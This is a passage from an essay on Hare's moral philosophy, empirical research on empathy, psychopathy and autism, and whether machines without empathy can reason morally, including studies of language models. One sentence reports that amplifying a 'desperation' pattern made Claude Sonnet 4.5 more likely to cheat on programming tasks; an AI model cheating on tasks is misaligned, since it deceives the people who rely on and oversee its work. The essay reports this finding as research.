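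In "Simulation and Interpersonal Utility" (1995), Goldman applied simulation to the problem of comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Parents who wonder which of two children will mind more about staying at home may imagine being each child in turn and compare the resulting states. As in Hare's theory, both states are then in one mind, but the comparison is accurate only if the parent's mind responds to the children's circumstances with about the same feelings and wishes as the children's minds do. Goldman thought that whether it does is a factual question that cognitive science could help answer. He also held that a belief can be justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't prove that the process is reliable. If human minds are sufficiently alike, parents can therefore be justified in making such comparisons without first refuting the sceptic.

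Goldman's account goes further than Hare's argument from analogy because it explains how an observer could compare the strength of feelings as well as their kind. The main difficulty remains, since a child who feels everything twice as strongly as his mother may still make the same choices as she would, and her simulation will not reveal the difference. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* raises another limit. An observer cannot fully identify with someone whose welfare depends on attributes that she could not acquire and still be herself. The paper proposes that she instead rely on sympathy and rank lives by what she wants for people out of concern for them. Hare could not adopt this proposal without assuming the concern that his argument was meant not to require.

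Hare is not committed to either account of mind-reading. His dentist may use a theory to discover what her patient wants, but to complete the role-taking she must also represent what it is like to want it. Simulation looks more promising, but it produces only pretend wishes. A detective who simulates a burglar can work out which window the burglar would choose without coming to want the silver. Conditional reflection requires the dentist to have a real preference, which she weighs against her other preferences when she decides what to prescribe. Simulation theory may explain how she learns the strength of her patient's wish, but it gives her no reason to move from a pretend wish to a real one.

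### How accurately people take perspectives

In 25 experiments reported in 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested whether trying to take another person's perspective helps people understand that person. They asked some participants to adopt the other person's point of view and gave others no such instruction. The participants judged emotions from faces and postures, told real smiles from fake ones, decided who was lying, and predicted which activities and products their spouses would like. Most people the researchers asked beforehand expected the instruction to help. It did not consistently help and, if anything, made participants slightly less accurate overall, while sometimes making them more confident. Participants who took the other's perspective relied less on their own opinions, but the guesses they made instead were no better. In the last experiment, participants became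 more accurate when they could learn the other person's views by talking to him.

The experiments support Hare's warning against using imagination to find out what other people feel. The dentist should ask her patient how he feels before she tries to imagine it.

Once the role-taker has the facts, she has to represent them at the right strength, and she can judge whether she has succeeded only by her own impression. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Brett Murphy and Scott Lilienfeld combined 85 studies, with more than 14,000 participants, that compared people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy with their performance on tests of it. The ratings accounted for only about 1 percent of the differences in performance, so people who feel sure that they have put themselves in someone's place are hardly more likely than others to have done it well.

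### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy seem to show that a person can know what others feel and not care. Most researchers identify them with the Psychopathy Checklist, which the Canadian psychologist Robert D. Hare (not R. M. Hare) developed. The checklist gives a score from 0 to 40, and lack of empathy is one of its items.

Much of the debate concerns a test that psychologists first used with children. *Psychopaths and blame* describes how children as young as three distinguish rules that depend on authority from rules that do not. They agree that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but say that pulling someone's hair is unacceptable even with the teacher's permission. In 1995, the British psychologist James Blair gave this test to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure hospitals. Only the other patients drew the distinction. The psychopaths were also less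 likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair inferred that they had never learned to connect wrongdoing with victims' distress, because that distress did not affect them in the usual way.

Unexpectedly, the psychopaths said that *all* the acts, including talking in class, would still be wrong if someone in authority permitted them. Blair suggested that patients who hoped for release wanted to show that they respected rules. If so, the test may have measured their wish to make a good impression.

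Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) changed the test to prevent this. They told 109 prison inmates with varying degrees of psychopathy in advance how many of the listed acts belonged to each kind, so an inmate who wanted to look good could no longer call everything morally wrong. Intelligence and some individual facets of psychopathy predicted how well inmates sorted the acts, but total psychopathy scores did not. The researchers concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to say that psychopaths do not know what is morally wrong. Their study is larger than Blair's and better protected against false answers, but a person can sort acts correctly by remembering what other people say about them.

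In a 2018 meta-analysis covering more than 4,000 participants, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found that psychopathy correlated only weakly with unusual moral judgement, at about 0.16 for decisions in moral dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning. A correlation of 0.16 means that psychopathy accounts for less than 3 percent of the differences between people's decisions. An average can also hide opposing effects. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) reports that the checklist's four facets had contrasting relations to moral decisions, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed.

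The findings also depend on which questions researchers ask. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, and that people can answer them without responding to anyone's distress. Psychopathic traits did affect people's judgements when they were asked separately about causing fear. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reports a study in which some American online workers said whether they themselves found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ both in their personal standards and in their understanding of society's.

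These studies all concern moral judgement, but Hare's principle concerns an earlier step, what happens when a person represents someone else's suffering. Brain imaging comes somewhat closer to that. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men films in which one hand caressed, hit or pushed away another. They later did similar things to the participants' own hands. In the control group, watching the films activated many of the brain regions that were active when the men experienced the touch themselves. The offenders showed less of this activation. When the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, the difference between the groups became much smaller. The offenders apparently were able to respond this way but seldom did so unprompted.

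In the same year, Jean Decety and colleagues scanned the brains of 121 prisoners while they looked at pictures of injuries to hands and feet. The 37 with the highest psychopathy scores showed typical responses when they imagined the injuries happening to themselves, but atypical ones when they imagined them happening to someone else. This fits Hare's account better than the usual picture of psychopathy would suggest. His principle concerns what a person wants for himself in the victim's place, and these men reacted to imagining themselves hurt. They lacked something closer to sympathy, which Hare does not require. But a prisoner can imagine his own finger in a door without imagining that he has another man's fears, so the experiment tested only a task related to role-taking but easier. The brain activity also does not prove that anyone felt or wanted anything.

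### Autism

In "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett compares psychopaths with autistic people. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling, but Kennett uses autistic people's accounts of their own lives to show that many are conscientious, dislike unfairness and are distressed to learn that they have hurt someone. If empathy were the source of moral concern, they should be as indifferent to morality as psychopaths, who can often read people well enough to manipulate them. Kennett concludes that moral agents need above all a concern to act on reasons, including reasons based on other people's interests. They want to know what they ought to do and try to do it. She considers this a point in favour of Kant against Hume, who based morality on sympathy.

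A common reply is that Kennett's argument fails to distinguish two kinds of empathy. The autistic agents she describes mainly have difficulty with cognitive empathy, and they may still be moved by other people's distress once they know about it. Blair reported in 1996 that autistic children distinguished moral from conventional rules, even those who failed tests of understanding that other people can have false beliefs. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues compared the brain responses of 18 autistic adults and 18 others while another person received painful shocks. Participants who had trouble identifying their own feelings showed a weaker response in the insula, a brain region involved in pain. Once the researchers accounted for this trouble, autism itself made no difference. The philosopher Victoria McGeer replied to Kennett in 2008 that autistic people's moral concern has its own emotional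 roots, including a strong desire for order.

Autistic people's difficulty with other minds may also be partly mutual. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) had 72 adults pass a story from person to person along chains of eight. Chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people lost more details than chains of either group alone. This would suggest that people more easily understand those who resemble them, as Hare's argument from analogy and Goldman's account of simulation both imply. But in a replication with more than 300 people, published in 2025, Crompton and colleagues found no reliable difference between the kinds of chain, so the earlier result may have been due to chance in a small sample.

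Kennett's conscientious agent can carry out much of Hare's procedure. She may be better at part of it than people who trust their intuition, because she knows that she has to ask. Suppose a colleague tells her that he dreads speaking in public, which she has never minded. She can ask what he would give up to avoid it and compare his dread with her own horror of the noise from hand dryers. Hare requires her to form a preference that matches her colleague's in direction and strength, but the feeling behind it can differ. It is uncertain whether such a comparison counts as knowing what public speaking is like for him. If it does not, Hare's standard also excludes many people who aren't autistic.

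In *Moral Agency*, Nailer (2022) instead describes the simplest moral agents as beings that can have desires about other individuals' mental states. This ability seems to develop in children at around 18 months, though autism may delay it. Justifying one's actions also requires the ability to think about reasons as reasons, which develops at three and a half or later. Neither ability involves sharing another person's feelings. But an agent who wants someone else to be happy already has something like sympathy, whereas Hare wanted to begin from what people want for themselves.

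### Prinz's case against empathy

The American philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further than Kennett. In "Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?", of which *Not By Empathy Alone* reproduces long extracts, he argues that people do not need empathy to make moral judgements, to learn to make them or to act on them. He means affective empathy, feeling what someone else feels. He does think that moral judgement involves emotions such as anger and guilt.

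He argues mainly from cases. We judge that a surgeon may not kill a healthy man for his organs, though we presumably feel more in total for the five patients who would live. A person who does not know what position she will have in society may favour helping the needy because she might be needy herself. The victim of a theft judges that the thief has wronged her, but it would be odd to say that she empathizes with herself. People condemn tax evasion without thinking of anyone it harms, and some condemn acts that have no victim, such as desecrating the grave of someone with no surviving relatives.

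Prinz disputes Blair's explanation of psychopathy. Psychopaths have shallow emotions generally, and he thinks this could explain both their lack of empathy and their trouble with morality. A child who feels little fear or sadness will not much mind punishment or losing a parent's affection, so the usual methods of moral education will not work on him. Empathy is also an unreliable guide for people who do feel it. In an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants read about Sheri, who was waiting for medical treatment. Most refused to move her ahead of patients in greater need. When the researchers encouraged them to empathize with her, most moved her up.

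In a comment below the extracts, one reader replies that empathy may be unnecessary for some moral judgements but irreplaceable for others, such as the judgement that one should help a stranger in pain. The reader adds that every emotion is prone to bias, so Prinz would need to name one that is less so and motivates people as well as empathy does. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen made a related reply in 2014, holding that moral judgement depends on empathy that people correct by asking how they would react from a standpoint that favours nobody. If he is right, Sheri's case shows what happens when people don't make that correction.

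Most of Prinz's examples do not count against Hare's view, because Hare would place them at the intuitive level. People who have learned a principle against cheating on taxes apply it without imagining anyone's loss, and Hare thought that they usually should. He could also agree with Prinz about Sheri, because the participants took up only her position and ignored those of the others on the waiting list. Prinz also describes a person who helps the needy in case she turns out to be one of them. She comes close to Hare's procedure, since she is thinking of what she wants for herself. But she has to know how bad it is to be needy in order to know how much help to ask for. That takes cognitive empathy, which Prinz does not argue against.

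Prinz and Hare differ more sharply over the desecrated grave. Prinz wants to describe how people judge, and the example shows that they condemn such acts without empathy. A critical thinker would ask whose preferences the act frustrates. If it frustrates nobody's, and a general principle of respect for graves does no good either, Hare would conclude that people ought to stop condemning it. He can accept that people often don't need empathy to make moral judgements, and still maintain that they cannot justify those judgements without putting themselves in the positions of those affected.

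### Evidence and a conceptual claim

Hare called conditional reflection a conceptual truth, so he could answer any apparent counterexample from psychology as he would the indifferent dentist, by denying that the person fully knows what the other's experience is like. Experiments can still show how much this reply depends on definition. If indifferent people consistently did worse at predicting what victims feel or how much victims would give to escape, Hare could point to something they did not know. If they did just as well on every such test, his only evidence that they lacked knowledge would be that they lacked the preference. The findings on psychopathy leave this open, because Aharoni and colleagues tested whether inmates could classify wrongs, and Meffert and colleagues tested whether their brains responded to films. Neither team asked what the men would want to happen to them if they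 were the victims and had the victims' fears.

Experiments can also help show how many people meet Hare's condition. The work on accuracy suggests that few do, except about strong and familiar experiences such as pain. The principle could therefore be true of anyone who fully knows another's preference but apply to hardly any real decisions. Hare would need a version for people who know roughly what others want and how much. A person with a rough idea of someone's wish might acquire a rough copy of it, a much weaker one, or none. Which of these happens is a psychological question that the meaning of "know" does not settle.

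## Why a machine without empathy is said to fall outside the theory

Everyone in Hare's examples already wants something. The creditor does not want to go to prison, the driver wants to park, and the dentist wants to catch up with her appointments. A machine may want nothing. Role-taking, in Hare's sense, ends with the thinker wanting what another person wants, for the case where the thinker is in that person's place. A machine that cannot come to want anything seems unable to take this last step, however much it knows about people.

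### The exclusion argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Thinking critically about what to do to other people requires role-taking.
2. Role-taking requires acquiring, for the case in which one is in another person's place, a preference with the same direction and strength as that person's.
3. A machine without empathy acquires no such preferences.
4. So a machine without empathy cannot think critically.

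The claim that a machine without empathy falls outside the theory is an inference from what Hare required of human thinkers. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Hare. She argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents (beings that can make moral judgements and act on them) because they feel neither pleasure nor pain.

Hare's 1963 example shows why a machine needs role-taking. If a robot took B's place as the creditor, it would have to consider whether it could accept going to prison in A's position. A robot with no objection to prison could accept this, and it could accept any other universal prescription just as easily. Universalizability restrains B only because he dreads prison. Hare's later principle of conditional reflection would restrain the robot too, if learning of A's aversion to prison could give the robot the same aversion.

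Whether a machine without empathy could acquire the preferences that Hare's role-taking requires depends partly on what "empathy" means. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good*, says that a moral machine needs empathy but not consciousness. She describes empathy as recognizing that others have their own thoughts and needs, reading signs such as tone of voice, and telling a toddler from a magazine rack. A machine could do all this without having any preference about what should happen to it if it were in the toddler's place. If "empathy" instead means sharing feelings, lacking it would prevent a machine from acquiring those preferences only if preferences have to be felt.

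### Goals without feelings

In Hare's broad sense of "preference", a delivery robot that regularly takes a longer route to avoid pedestrians prefers not to hit them. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) defends a similar view of desire. In its example, Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard. She need not feel anything in particular to want the marker, or to have the further aim of sharing what she knows. On a popular account, a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. Some philosophers instead define desire by pleasure, but they face the objection that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the desire and the pleasure must be different things.

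Defining desire by what it does may count too many things as having desires. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold, but hardly anyone thinks it wants a warm room. Hare's procedure suggests one way to exclude it, because a role-taker must be able to think of the same situation with the positions reversed. Semler mentions the generality constraint, which says that a being that can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Similarly, a dentist who can think of herself drilling her patient's tooth can think of him drilling hers. A thermostat can't do this, but a machine that represents several people's positions might be able to.

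Such a machine could still lack the concern for itself that Hare's argument needs. The dentist's new preference is about what happens to *her* in the patient's place, and Rabinowicz traces it to the concern she already has for herself. Designers could give a dental robot the goal of sparing patients pain but leave it indifferent to its own treatment. Semler notes that a being without consciousness might have more desires about others than about itself, since it would not enjoy getting its own way.

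This robot would wait for the anaesthetic to work, and patients might prefer it to many dentists. But its goal resembles sympathy, which Hare's argument does not use. The robot would reach Hare's verdict but could not follow his reasoning, because it wants nothing for itself.

### Knowing what pain is like

Hare's view of knowledge gives the exclusion argument better support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his view that nobody can know how other people are suffering without knowing how that kind of suffering feels. If a machine that has never felt anything does not know what suffering is like, it lacks the full knowledge that Hare thought would give it a matching preference.

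Véliz makes a similar point with philosophers' zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to us and behave as we do but have no experiences. A zombie standing on a woman's foot will move when she says that it hurts, but Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to her reason, because it has never felt pain. A robot that offers to carry a stranger's heavy groceries has no idea how aching arms feel, so the stranger's struggle is only an instruction to it. Véliz thinks that people need some experience of pleasure and pain to start from, though they need not have had every kind of pain they respond to. Someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour. For a machine that has felt neither pleasure nor pain, she writes, values are only "items on a list".

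Semler denies that moral understanding has to start from one's own experience. Having been sad does not make someone understand depression, and a depressed friend might resent being told that it does. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Semler thinks that a machine could learn from descriptions, behaviour and brain activity that someone is in pain. It could also know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels.

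Her examples show that people can understand experiences very unlike their own. She acknowledges that the examples do not show that a being with no experiences could do the same, because everyone in them has felt something. She thinks her opponents have to explain what a minimal experience of one's own would add.

Hare explains the case of severe pain by saying that wanting it to stop is part of what it is like. A machine may know that the patient wants the drilling to stop, and how much he would give up to stop it, without wanting anything itself. Such knowledge may be enough for Semler, who wants to show that a machine could know its obligations and act on them. But Hare needs the knowledge itself to bring a preference with it, so Véliz's account of understanding suits him better.

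But many preferences have little to do with feeling. When a man wants his family to scatter his ashes at sea, there may be no feeling for anyone else to reproduce, and a machine is no worse placed than a person to understand his wish. An argument from experience would therefore exclude machines from thinking critically about matters that involve feeling, such as painful dental treatment, but not obviously about matters such as funeral arrangements.

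Designers might also program the machine to make the connection that Hare thought knowledge supplies. Whenever it estimated that someone objected to something with a strength of 8, it would adopt a goal of strength 8 against that thing happening to it if it were that person. The machine would then satisfy the principle of conditional reflection by design. Hare considered the principle a conceptual truth, so he might say that the machine only imitates role-taking. But if the principle is instead a requirement of rationality, as Rabinowicz suggests, the machine may meet it without feeling anything.

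Nobody could tell from the machine's treatment of the patient whether it had adopted such a goal. It will never be the patient, so the goal can only affect how it treats him. A machine that simply gave his wish a weight of 8 would treat him the same way.

### Evidence from language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict text from large amounts of human writing, and further training shapes how they answer. Researchers can use them to test parts of the exclusion argument, especially the premise that a machine acquires no matching preferences.

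Language models are good at working out what people feel. In 2025, Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave six of them five tests of emotional intelligence. The questions describe situations and ask, for example, what someone probably feels or how best to handle the feeling. The models averaged 81 percent correct, compared with 56 percent for people in earlier studies. These results suggest that a machine can have cognitive empathy, at least for situations that a short text can describe, but they do not show that it acquires any preference from working out what someone feels.

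Also in 2025, Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguished predicting another agent's behaviour from adapting one's own behaviour to it. In simple repeated games, language models could often predict what a partner would do and still fail to choose the best response. Hare's second premise involves a similar gap between knowing what someone wants and acquiring a preference because of it. But a player can adapt to a partner purely to win, so success in these games would not be role-taking either.

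Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The larger models chose more consistently, as if they were following a single scale of value. This supports the view that a machine can have preferences in Hare's broad sense. But those preferences were not impartial. GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth much more than lives in others. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that small changes in how researchers ask such questions can change the values a model appears to have, so the consistency may partly depend on the method.

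In 2026, researchers at Anthropic found patterns of internal activity in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to emotions such as fear and desperation. Strengthening some of these patterns changed what the model did. Strengthening the desperation pattern, for example, made it more likely to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers called these patterns functional emotions and said they did not imply that the model felt anything.

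This study weakens the assumption that a machine cannot have anything that functions like an emotion. It does not show that when the model represents a user's fear, it acquires a matching preference about what should happen to it if it were in the user's place. Asking the model would not settle this, because it could describe such a preference by imitating human writing.

People often find language models' replies comforting. Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht (2025) found that readers rated AI replies to personal stories as more compassionate than human replies, including those of trained crisis workers. In separate studies that year, Matan Rubin and colleagues found that participants generally judged AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when led to believe that a person had written them. They apparently wanted someone to share their feelings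 or care about them, as well as to find the right words. Because both papers measured readers' reactions, their findings bear on whether a machine can appear empathic but do not affect Hare's premises.

### Computing everyone's preferences

A machine might reach the right verdicts without role-taking by working out everyone's preferences and adding them up. In the case of the three bicycles, it would recommend leaving them alone, as a preference utilitarian would.

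The essay *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* began as part of a paper that formalizes preference utilitarianism using Bayesian inference, a way of revising probabilities based on evidence. The essay suggests that other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalize. A machine using this method might infer how strongly a cyclist objects to having her bicycle moved from how far she will walk to keep it where it is. It would still need to put her objection and the driver's wish on one scale, a problem Hare did not solve for people either.

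Facts about preferences could at least settle questions that only a machine would find difficult. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) mention a puzzle called Cake or Death, in which a machine is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. People can answer this from common sense, which machines have only if someone provides it. A machine that counted preferences could answer it by learning that people strongly prefer being baked a cake to being killed.

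In their 2000 article "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed how to build moral machines. Allen recalled in an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that he had started by asking whether ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could "in fact be computed". He was not an ethicist, so he asked Varner, who was, to join him. DeBaets reports that the three also proposed a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. They doubted that the test would be enough, because people often act immorally and we may not accept the same behaviour from machines.

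A test like this covers only the machine's answers, but in Hare's theory it also matters what the machine does with them. If the machine only prints "You ought to leave the bicycles", the driver can read this as information, and he makes a moral judgement only if he accepts it himself. If the machine is driving the car and looks for another space because of its calculation, its conclusion guides its own conduct, as prescriptivity requires.

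The philosopher James Moor would use the term "explicit ethical agent" for a machine that could identify moral considerations and work out a response. He reserved the term "full ethical agent" for one that also had consciousness, intentionality and free will. Véliz argues that the two categories are the same, because nothing can identify moral problems and respond adequately to them without sentience.

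Even the machine that drives the car may not be thinking critically. Hare's thinker works out from the facts and the logic of "ought" that he has to add up everyone's preferences, whereas the machine adds them up because its designers programmed it to. It follows the principle "Satisfy preferences as far as possible" much as a child follows "Keep your promises", and it may never be able to assess whether the principle is right. It would then be like a prole who has a single principle and applies it exceptionally well. But if universalizability and role-taking do not by themselves require anyone to add up preferences, a human utilitarian also starts with an assumption that Hare's argument did not supply.

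Varner, who defended Hare's theory in a 2012 book, gives an account of acquiring preferences that may suit machines better. Berkey (2012) quotes it in *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition*, a review of the book. A person acquires everyone's preferences by willing the option that would best satisfy those preferences if she had to undergo everyone's experiences in random order. This resembles Harsanyi's device, in which a person chooses as if she had an equal chance of being anyone. But here the driver assumes that he will live through the result as himself and as all three owners, so he is not gambling on which person he will be.

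A machine could calculate what to choose on this assumption without acquiring a new desire. But if it had no experiences, it would be assuming something that could never happen to it. Berkey also objects that Hare and Varner say little about why the logic of moral words should require anyone to maximize in this way.

### The amoralist

Hare's theory already allows for people who do not think morally. The amoralist understands what "ought" means but declines to use it. B, for example, might do this in order to jail A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this possibility to Hare's view that no "is" entails an "ought". However much someone knows about other people's preferences, he remains free to decline to moralize.

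The amoralist can do everything that role-taking requires, including coming to dread prison in A's place as much as A does, but he chooses not to ask what he ought to do. A machine that cannot acquire this dread cannot choose whether to ask. It may still produce sentences containing "ought", but only in the inverted-commas sense, which reports what other people would say.

Other people can also appeal to the amoralist's interests. In *Moral Thinking* Hare argued that parents who cared only about their child's own good would still bring him up to be moral, partly because the easiest way to seem honest is to be honest. An amoralist can weigh this against what he would gain by cheating. The argument gives no reason for honesty to a machine without goals. A machine with goals might benefit from people's trust, but might also find it much easier than a person does to keep up a pretence.

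People can hold the amoralist responsible for how he treats others. Véliz thinks it would be pointless to blame an algorithm, and that locking a robot in a cell would be mere theatre, because the robot does not value freedom. She also warns that blaming machines would excuse the people who design and use them. This is a good reason to be careful about calling machines moral agents, but it does not show that they cannot be.

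In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended what they called "mind-less morality". According to DeBaets, their criteria were whether an agent interacts with its surroundings, acts autonomously and adapts. They argued that a program can be morally accountable as the source of moral good or evil without being responsible for it, because responsibility also requires the right intentional states. Véliz replies that calling something a moral agent already means treating it as a proper object of praise or blame. Hare's standard differs from both because it requires that an agent be able to prescribe universally. A program could meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions without being able to do that.

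Véliz also wrote in 2021 that people cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently. This fairly described programs that screen job applicants or target advertisements. Language models now often change their answers when a user gives them a reason. Véliz could reply that the reason does not matter to the model because the model feels nothing. But her case would then depend much more on the absence of feeling, since the model's behaviour no longer supports her case as clearly.

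### Principles without compunction

Hare's prole cannot think critically either, but he can follow principles that others have chosen for him, and a machine might do the same. Charisi and colleagues describe a program that uses a version of Ross's theory. Its designers give it a ranked list of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other parts of the system identify which principles each available action would violate, and the program chooses the action that is least unethical according to the ranking.

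If the designers ranked promises above hospitality, this program would take the children on the picnic even if the friend from Australia would never be in Oxford again. The father in Hare's example can reconsider which principle should give way, but only the designers can do that for the program.

Designers can also train a machine on examples instead of explicit rules. According to Berkey, Varner suggested that intuitive thinking may work like a connectionist network, which learns patterns by adjusting the links between many simple units, while critical thinking is more like deduction from stated rules. Charisi and colleagues mention a program that learned principles from pairs of actions, one more ethical than the other. A machine trained this way can pick up its teachers' prejudices along with their good judgement, as children do, so somebody still has to examine what it has learned.

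Neither kind of machine has to feel compunction, which Hare valued partly because it helps people resist temptation. DeBaets expects machines to need this protection less, because they would probably not be selfish or lust after power. But she thinks they might interpret situations too literally, or get stuck in an endless loop when choosing between priorities.

Compunction also makes people hesitate before breaking a principle and try to make amends afterwards. Designers could give a machine some of these habits. Before breaking a promise, it could check for alternatives, and afterwards it could tell the person affected, offer compensation and ask its supervisors to review the principle. This might be enough for a machine that schedules deliveries, but a child might still mind that a machine guardian was not sorry for cancelling a picnic.

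People would also have to choose a machine's principles based on the mistakes machines make. In one of Véliz's examples, a programmer wants a machine to avoid making people suffer and tells it not to make them frown or cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate a child. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine would still go wrong in cases nobody had foreseen.

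Hare based his case for fairly general principles on human limitations. A machine can store a far longer principle than any person could remember, but its designers may not be able to predict how it will apply every clause. The best principles for machines might therefore differ from those for people, and someone capable of critical thinking would have to find them.

### Agents and patients

A being can be a moral patient, one whose interests count, without being a moral agent. A dog cannot ask what it ought to do, but if it can suffer, Hare's critical thinker has to put himself in its place. So even if machines cannot think critically, it does not follow that people may treat them however they like.

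Varner used Hare's theory to work out how people should treat animals. According to Berkey, Varner compared animals' bodies and behaviour with ours, and concluded that probably all vertebrates can feel pain, while invertebrates other than cephalopods (such as octopuses) cannot. He called animals with a conscious sense of their own past and future "near-persons", which include great apes, whales and dolphins, elephants, and members of the crow family.

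Near-persons can dread future suffering and have plans that people may frustrate, so Varner recommended stricter everyday principles for treating them than for merely sentient animals. He reserved the term "person" for beings that can also tell the story of their own lives, and thought that only humans clearly can.

These categories do not fit language models well. A model can write a life story on request, an ability that Varner associated with persons, but it lacks the kind of nervous system that led him to think fish or birds feel pain. Its statements about feelings are also weak evidence that it has any, because it learned to write from people who have them.

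Hare said that being a stove was like being a mountain or a tree. He could consider it, but he could not care what would happen to him if he became one. A critical thinker can therefore leave the stove's position out of his calculations. The exclusion argument reverses the roles, since it is about whether a machine can want anything for itself in a person's position.

A machine with goals is a harder case than a stove. In *Adventures in space racism*, Novelli (2015) argues that passing the usual kind of Turing test is not a good reason to attribute moral standing under any theory that bases it on the capacity for desire. Preference utilitarianism appears to be such a theory, but Hare still has to say whether goals without feelings count as preferences.

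Semler suggests that a machine without consciousness could be a moral agent but not a moral patient, a combination Hare cannot easily accept. If goals without feelings are preferences, the machine has preferences on which to base prescriptions, but they must also be counted when anyone decides what ought to be done. A company could then run 1,001 copies of a program, each with a goal of strength 1, and outweigh a person who objected with a strength of 1,000. If preferences must be felt, the copies cannot outweigh the person, but the machine has no preferences with which to put itself in anyone's place.

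Hare could count unfelt goals as preferences when asking whether a machine can think morally, but ignore them when adding up the preferences of those affected. This would fit the view Rabinowicz attributes to him, that only experiences matter. But Hare meant the equal weight of preferences to follow from universalizability, which does not refer to experience. He would need a further reason to ignore the machine's goals, and that reason might also exclude a man's wish to have his ashes scattered at sea.
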